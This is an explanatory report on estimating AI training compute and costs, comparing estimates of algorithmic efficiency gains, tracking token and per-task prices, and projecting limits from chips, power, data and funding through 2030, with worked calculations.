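Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). If 100,000 of these chips run at 35% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is

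$$10^5 \times (9.89\times10^{14}) \times 0.35 \times (7.78\times10^{6}) \approx 2.7\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%, which would give 2.3 to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other missing details can matter more. MedBERT's developers didn't report the number format their medical model used or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and this alone could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it knows the model's size and training data.

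Trying both methods helps. Suppose the 100,000 chips trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the model uses 300 billion parameters per token. Counting operations gives 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the hardware figure. Either the report about the chips is wrong or most of the computing went to something other than pretraining.

When neither method is possible, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits S-shaped curves of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would produce the new model's scores. These estimates are useless for studying how compute affects scores, because they are derived from an assumed relationship between the two, and Epoch AI warns analysts to exclude them.

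Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate in its database a 90% margin of error. The margin is a factor of 3 if the important details are public, 10 if some are ambiguous, and about 31 if the estimate is mostly speculation. GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. At that margin, an estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a 90% range of about 9 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

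### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and on data written by other models, and both can use a lot of compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from it, which takes about six. The 300-billion-parameter model in the example would have to write and learn from about 100 trillion tokens to account for the missing 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider can't check this without knowing how many attempts the model made and how many the developer threw away. The hardware method includes this work if the chip count includes the chips used for it, but chips usually run further below their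 peak when they generate text, so assuming 35% of peak may be too high.

It is also unclear what belongs in the total. Epoch AI includes the compute used to train any pretrained model a developer builds on, but records fine-tuning separately. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the small model's total normally leaves out the large model's compute. Failed runs and small trials don't count towards the total either, although the developer couldn't have built the model without them.

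### From FLOP to dollars

The usual way to turn compute into a cost is to multiply chip-hours by the price of one chip-hour. The 90-day run takes 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs $432 million.

A developer that owns its chips can instead count their depreciation during the run as a cost. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, and lasts four years, using 100,000 chips for 90 days costs about $250 million. Epoch AI's formula for power, which includes the rest of the server and cooling, gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, or 138 megawatts in total. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $21 million. The rental price and the cost of owning differ partly because the owner of rented chips wants a profit and has to cover the hours when nobody rents them.

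Neither figure is the cost of developing the capability. If the final run used a quarter of the project's compute, renting all of that compute would cost $1.7 billion, compared with $432 million for the final run alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A company that copies the result later can skip many of the failed experiments, so the first developer's total spending is a poor guide to what the second will pay.

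### Seven systems out of 62

Costa's audit of the public evidence, which runs to 12 August 2026, found very few systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon:

| | Systems | Compute estimate | METR horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who wants to know how much ten times more compute lengthens the time horizon has only seven data points from this sample. The systems with more compute are also mostly newer and have better algorithms, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms.

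Compute estimates tend to be missing for closed models. Developers of open-weight models tend to publish the model's size and the amount of training data, so anyone can calculate the training compute. METR mostly tests the strongest models, which are usually closed. Closed developers also seem to be getting more secretive, since none of the closed 2026 releases in the audit has a compute estimate. Because the gaps aren't random, an analyst can't reasonably fill them in from the other systems. That would mean guessing the compute of this year's best closed models from older closed models and from open-weight models, whose developers often have far fewer chips.

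Costa chose the systems in the audit partly because their records suited the planned analysis, and he lists four known releases that he left out. A fuller sample could have different proportions, but most of the leading closed models would still have no published compute figures.

Even with more compute estimates, the horizons would have to be comparable across task suites. Costa's comparison of seven systems on METR's old and new suites suggests that gaps between systems are wider on the new one. If tenfold more compute made horizons four times as long on the old suite, it would make them about 5.3 times as long on the new one, even though the models were the same.

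The evidence for this is only moderate. On logarithmic scales, the slope linking the two suites is 1.21. A slope of 1 would mean that changing suites multiplied every horizon by the same factor. Dropping any one system leaves the slope between 1.13 and 1.28, so no single system explains the result. But with so few systems, the test can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 systems. Costa also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would tend to flatten the slope, so the true difference between the suites could be larger.

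### How fast the compute requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls as algorithms and data improve. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an early image classifier, took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the level chosen. Better algorithms seem to matter little for an easy level, because old methods would soon have reached it with extra compute alone. They seem to account for nearly all the progress when the level is so hard that old methods might never have reached it.

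Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula that includes time:

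$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Each year, better methods make a model of fixed size N perform like a larger one, at rate g_N, and make a fixed dataset of size D as useful as one with more text, at rate g_D. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at rate g_N + g_D. For example, if effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, or a little under threefold growth a year.

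The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could distort the result considerably, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

The 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, by Ho and colleagues, measures performance by benchmark capability instead of loss. It first finds how much capability extra compute buys within a single family of models, where the training methods stay the same, and assumes

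$$\text{capability} = k\ln F + b$$

Suppose k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the training compute F needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, it falls about sixfold in a year.

Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, and all three were versions of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall per year, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The estimated fall is very sensitive to k because of the exponent, and nobody knows why k is so much lower for Llama 3.1.

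MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of about a dozen levels on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then fits a line to their compute over time. The median fall in compute is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

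The average depends heavily on one level, where compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold. Trend lines fitted over such short periods can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute required would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

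A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that inefficient models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter accepted that this objection was wrong. But he still thought that the method was unreliable and that later models look better partly because their developers tune them for benchmarks. His own forecast was nonetheless quite close to the author's. He expected some model to match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, within a year using about 13 times less training compute than the 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP Epoch AI estimated for that model.

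### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI measures how quickly others can catch up with a level that some model has already reached. This differs from how much further the leading developer can get with a fixed amount of compute by using better methods. Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the original's. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so catch-up rates can greatly overstate how fast the frontier would advance without more compute. They are still useful for predicting when a capability will spread.

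Some gains also appear only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations. It defines the gain as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match what the old one does with C. Together, the innovations cut the compute needed by about eightfold. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 22-fold, so the innovations partly overlap. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012–2023.

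The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, which nearly all language models use today. Transformers needed 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, transformers reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla balance of model size and data by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

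If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute C as C^0.35. If compute quadruples every year, the measured gain over LSTMs rises by about 60% a year even if nobody invents anything, while the gain over last year's transformer is zero. This trend would stop if compute stopped growing, and small developers would gain much less from it than large ones.

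However, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the large savings are extrapolated from much smaller scales. Gundlach and colleagues may also have missed ways to make LSTMs work better at scale, since few people have looked for them.

Better data could explain much of the remaining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compare the effects of better training text and better model recipes, using open datasets and designs from 2019 to 2025. Better text accounted for more of the improvement, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues, however, think most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The gain from data probably depends a lot on how progress is measured. Developers can write training text that resembles the tasks in a benchmark,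 which should raise scores on that benchmark more than it lowers loss on ordinary articles.

The main estimates are therefore measuring rather different things:

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 3× | 2–5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Benchmark index score | 16× or 57× | 2–200× |
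| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, in scaling experiments | 2× | not given |

MIRI's interval is for the author's overall guess of 20-fold. Epoch AI reports that recalculating the first estimate with newer data widened its interval to 1.5–64×. Epoch AI's writer guesses tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, and calls the evidence shoddy.

Other figures near threefold are less independent than they look. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. The Gundlach estimate starts from the falling price of open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. It measures how efficiently finished models run, which need not improve at the same rate as training efficiency.

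The compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has probably been falling several-fold a year. A 60-fold annual fall is the wrong assumption for forecasting the frontier, because it measures how quickly developers catch up to capabilities that already exist. A forecast that assumes a threefold fall may leave out most of the gains from later stages of training.

### The price of a token

What a user pays depends on the price of running the finished model. The median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The median can fall just because more small models go on sale, so it doesn't track the price of a fixed capability.

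*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and compares two ways of tracking prices. A matched-model index follows each model's own price. If an old model stays at $10 and a much better one launches at $10, this index doesn't move. A hedonic index uses the models on sale to estimate how price rises with capability, then compares the price of the same capability in different months. This index counts the better model's launch as a price cut.

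From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average posted price of the models in the sample rose slightly. Buyers got more capability for their money because new models were better. Companies seldom cut the prices of old ones.

Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall, though the interval for those months is wide enough to include a moderate drop.

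A 40% fall is much smaller than the tenfold annual declines that Zhu cites from some other studies. Those studies track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, and one of them found falls from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the score. One cheap new model can lower that price sharply, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will therefore save much more than the index implies.

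The index is also sensitive to the distances between models on the capability scale, so unequal steps on that scale can affect it. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that might be contaminated, the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the annual fall became much smaller under two of his three ways of handling measurement error. The index also uses public list prices, which don't include large customers' discounts.

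### The price of a completed task

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper work, because newer models may use more of them. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Suppose an old model uses 100,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million and succeeds 30% of the time. Each attempt costs $1, so each success costs $3.33 on average. A new model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 400,000, so each attempt costs $2. If it succeeds half the time, each success costs $4, which is more than before even though tokens are half the price. If it succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $2.50. These figures leave out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded.

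A more expensive model can cost less overall if it reaches the answer in fewer steps. More reasoning can also lower the total cost. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost about half as much at maximum effort as with no reasoning.

Providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and they give a large discount on reused input, which is text they have recently processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At low effort, output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the cost, while reused input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost. Price comparisons often assume three input tokens for every output token, as Zhu's does. At Kimi K3's prices, that mix would cost about six times as much per token as the agents' mix did. But agents reread their long transcripts at every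 step, so their total cost can still be high.

The evidence on price per task is mixed. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu finds no clear decline in price per task after adjusting for quality, but his data can't be used to test their result. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. He also had only one set of token counts, from mid-2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month.

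### How soon a capability becomes cheap

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, any company with the hardware can offer the same capability, and competition should push the price towards the cost of running it. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore roughly measures how long a capability stays expensive or exclusive. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, though the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied about two.

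If the lag is eight months, the efficiency estimates suggest that the follower needs about half as much compute if efficiency improves threefold a year, about a fifth at tenfold, and about a fifteenth at 57-fold. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months using less compute. Epoch AI thinks this is less mysterious if efficiency improves several-fold a year, particularly if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation.

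The lag is a less reliable guide to price because closed developers also sell small, cheap models, which can bring the price down before any open-weight model arrives. For example, small versions of GPT-5 were among the new models behind the September 2025 fall in Zhu's index.

The open-weight release matters more than the price to someone who wants to remove the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests or close accounts, but developers have no such control over a model that people run on their own machines.

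## Whether chips, power, data and money will be available

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Before extending that trend to 2030, a forecaster has to check that developers could get enough chips, electricity and text. The usual method is to estimate how much of each input one developer could have by the target year, convert each amount into the largest training run it would support, and take the smallest:

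$$C_{\max} = \min\left(C_{\text{power}},\ C_{\text{chips}},\ C_{\text{data}},\ C_{\text{latency}}\right)$$

Latency, the time signals take to travel between and within chips, limits how fast a model can be trained. The model learns from one batch of text before it starts the next, so a run that needs too many batches can't finish in a reasonable time, however many chips it has.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

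Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* used this method in 2024 to estimate the following ranges for 2030. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Input | What one developer could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, linked campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
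| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

The overall answer was about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. Power would run short first and chips second.

The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s using 27 MW of power. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

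On the supply side, it expected US data centres to have 90 GW of capacity in 2030 and other uses to take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company got a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would have about 8 GW. This figure is sensitive to the estimate of total capacity. If the total were 10% lower and other uses still took 60 GW, AI would have 30% less power.

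The smallest of several uncertain amounts is likely to be lower than the individual estimates suggest. If power and chips each had a 50% chance of being sufficient for a given training run, and the two were unrelated, the chance that both were sufficient would be only 25%. Epoch AI assumed that they are related, since a country that invests heavily in chips will probably also build power plants.

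The estimate covers what is technically feasible. It doesn't predict whether anyone will pay for it.

### Chips and memory

The 2024 analysis projected that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30–100% annually and that each new chip would be 44% faster than the previous year's, so the total computing power of each year's chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is within the projected range.

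The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and around 20 million by May, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that installed capacity will grow by a factor of 2.3 each year. At that rate, the total would pass 500 million by mid-2030. A company with a quarter of that total would have more than the 100 million in the 2024 analysis's central estimate.

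In 2024 the main obstacles to making more AI chips were the supply of high-bandwidth memory and packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, planned to raise its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and one analyst firm expected volume to grow by only 45% a year. Much of the growth in 2024 came from converting production lines that had made ordinary memory, which can't continue indefinitely. Sales have kept growing so far despite these obstacles, but the sales figures don't show how much faster growth would have been without them.

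The supply of AI chips no longer depends on Nvidia alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips have the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice what Broadcom shipped the quarter before. But Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Chinese developers face a tighter limit because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a set of 500 systems and China had 15%. Neither comparison separates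 the effect of export controls from other differences, such as how much companies spend.

### Power

The record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, outpacing power because newer chips do more computing per watt. Both rates are faster than those *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports for 2019–2025, when power doubled every year and performance every nine months.

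On those slower trends, a 2030 machine would use 9 GW, cost $200 billion and perform 2 × 10²² operations per second. At 40% utilisation for nine months, it would deliver about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost exactly the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI produced both figures, along with most of the public data on this subject, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 GW, the low end of what the 2024 analysis expected from a single campus by 2030. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 9 GW around the end of 2028. As of June 2026, the largest site planned for January 2028 was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, a little below the roughly 5 million that the seven-month doubling trend would give. Companies may still announce bigger sites, but large building projects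 often finish late.

Electricity grids grow much more slowly than data centres. The 2024 analysis reported that new US power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, and that transmission lines typically took about ten years to complete. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, according to Epoch AI (2025). They can avoid part of the wait by building next to a power plant, as Amazon did at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, though two utilities tried to limit it to 300 of the 960 megawatts it wanted. They can also pay for new gas or solar plants, which take less than two years to build. The cost is manageable because power would add only about 40% to the price of the chips in 2030.

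Developers can also spread a training run over several campuses. The sites have to exchange updates after each batch, which takes about 110 milliseconds on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. That allows some 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, this limits a run to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance alone does not prevent runs of the size expected for 2030.

### Money

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

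*AI in 2030* puts the leading developers' revenue growth at about threefold a year. If a company's compute bill grows fourfold a year and its revenue threefold, the bill more than doubles relative to revenue in three years, and investors have to cover the difference.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also stretching their finances. In June, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would need loans, new shares or savings to cover the difference. Spending on computing infrastructure had already reached 1.4% of US GDP, twice its share before the AI boom. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

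*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If compute now grows fourfold a year, it would then grow about 1.5-fold a year. Growth could slow this much without a physical shortage. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates is improving 1.35-fold a year.

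### How long a run can usefully last

A developer could get a bigger run from the same chips by letting it continue for longer. But a run that starts earlier uses older methods and hardware. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run of length L that has to end on a fixed date has an effective size proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

This is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's estimate, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months.

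Frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach this limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same formula gives a limit of only 4.6 months. The calculation assumes that developers can't switch to better methods during a run.

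### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised in 2024, estimate the stock of public text from the size of Google's index:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{web pages} \times \text{bytes per page} \times \text{tokens per byte}$$

If there are 250 billion web pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each, and one token for every 4 bytes, the stock of text is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number raises the median estimate to 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The stock grows by at most 10% a year.

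Much of that text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues assume, based on filtering experiments, that developers can use 10–40% of it. Developers can also train on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggest that even unlimited repetition makes a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size, and Villalobos and colleagues cap this multiple at 5. If developers keep a fifth of the text and repetition makes it worth about four times its size, they have about 400 trillion effective tokens.

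The amount a run needs follows from the Chinchilla balance of 20 tokens per parameter:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 400 trillion tokens. If the trends of 2024 continue, developers would reach that scale and run out of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. If they train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, using five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, they would run out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

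The compute needed for a well-balanced training run rises with the square of the data, so any error in the estimated amount of data produces a larger error in the estimated compute. If the web holds 130 trillion tokens instead of 510 trillion, the largest well-balanced run shrinks about fifteenfold, to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

More training data has not always produced a clearly better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than was used for any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5.

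### What can replace it

Images and video are plentiful, but estimates of how many text tokens they are worth are mostly guesswork. The 2024 analysis assumes 22 tokens per image or second of video, with a range of 2 to 290. This adds about 400 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI thought could allow training runs ten times larger. Villalobos and colleagues count about 1,650 trillion tokens of images and video but conclude that this is too little to prevent a shortage.

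Developers can't realistically fill the gap by paying people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers who pay experts therefore buy much smaller amounts of specialised material, such as hard problems with answers that a program can check.

Models can write training text for other models, but this takes compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one, which has N parameters. The new model will have about 3.2N parameters, so training it on D tokens takes 6 × 3.2N × D, or about 19ND, operations. Epoch AI assumes that the current model can write text of the required quality if it reasons at ten times the usual length. Producing D tokens then takes 10 × 2N × D, or 20ND, operations. Generating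 the text and training on it therefore requires about twice as much compute as training on human text.

In 2024 nobody had shown that synthetic text, meaning text generated by AI models, works for pretraining a frontier model. Models that train repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text helps. A program can check synthetic code or arithmetic and discard what is wrong, but if the checker makes mistakes, generating more candidates eventually stops improving the data. Epoch AI called the evidence mixed and left synthetic text out of its estimate.

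Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human-written data because the model learns from its own attempts in an environment, a set of tasks with tools and an automatic grader. *AI in 2030* argues that compute could therefore keep growing even if human-written data grows much more slowly. In an extreme case, DeepMind used about 100 times more compute to generate games for AlphaGo Zero than to train the network on them.

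But most work lacks the perfect rules that Go has. *Slowdown After 2028* cites signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has. If so, training environments couldn't fully replace text. Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling on success rates, which is the clearest measured limit, but their result doesn't show how far new environments would raise it.

### How laboratories divide their compute

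Developers put a much smaller share of their compute into a single training run than the roughly 80% that the 2024 analysis assumed they could. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, and final training runs are a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips, about a tenth of the 26% that the 2024 analysis allowed.

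Most of the remaining research compute goes to experiments, which frontier companies run to find out which ideas work before committing months of computing to one training recipe. Experiments use chips less fully than a final training run does, so they account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

Published figures for how AI resources are divided between training, research and serving users don't fully agree. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving users, while Epoch AI elsewhere puts training and research together at about $5 billion. The difference may arise because the $1 billion for research is spread over several years. Epoch AI separately estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. For late 2027,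 AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data and about 20% for training runs, but these figures are part of a scenario, not measurements.

Because a company divides its compute among training runs, experiments and users, its largest run can shrink while its total compute grows. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's research budget was rising towards $9 billion a year. A company can also enlarge its next run without buying chips by giving less compute to experiments or users, but it would then improve its methods more slowly or lose revenue.

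### A run ten times larger

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though companies may have done larger ones without disclosing them. To see what would limit a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, suppose it lasts 180 days, which is within the nine-month limit, and achieves 35% of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput. Each H100-equivalent then contributes 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run needs about 930,000 of them.

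OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Half served users. If a third of the other half is available for the final run, it gets one sixth of the total, or 290,000. Applying the same share to OpenAI's 2026 budget, with chips at $2 an hour, gives these limits:

| Input | Amount available | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 290,000 H100-equivalents | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
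| Power at one site | all of New Carlisle: 1.1 GW, 700,000 H100-equivalents | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI's money, 2026 | $8.3 billion | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Text | 400 trillion effective tokens | 6 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸ |

The number of chips OpenAI can spare is the limiting factor. A single site also lacks enough power, but linking two sites would solve that. There is enough text unless the total supply is near the low end of the estimated range.

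OpenAI's total computing power would have to grow 3.2-fold for the run to use the same share of it. That total quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it grows three- to fourfold in 2026, it will reach the required size around the end of the year. Electricity supply could still delay this. At the 2025 ratio of electricity to computing power, the larger fleet would need about 6 GW instead of 1.9 GW, though newer chips should reduce that.

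The date depends heavily on the assumption that the final run gets one-third of research compute. If it gets only a tenth, the run becomes possible in late 2027 or early 2028, assuming the same growth. If OpenAI had stopped all its experiments and other research at the end of 2025, it could have reached 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the chips it already had.

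## Projecting trends, and the effect of AI on its own development

Estimates of chips and power can show that a bigger training run is possible, but not when AI systems will gain a particular ability. The simplest way to estimate that date is to extend the trend in past results. A forecaster has to choose what to measure, where the data should start, which curve to fit and what level of performance counts as having the ability.

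### From 16 hours to 200

If the time horizon is the measure and the curve is exponential, the time left before it reaches a threshold is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

Here h₀ is today's horizon, H is the threshold and d is the doubling time. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, about the limit of what METR's old suite could measure, and the threshold is 200 hours, or five working weeks. The horizon has to grow 12.5-fold, which takes 3.6 doublings. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes 13 months. At the two ends of METR's interval, 2.1 and 4.9 months, it takes 8 and 18 months. Counting from May 2026, when METR put Claude Mythos Preview on its chart, the horizon would reach the threshold in June 2027, with a range from January to November 2027.

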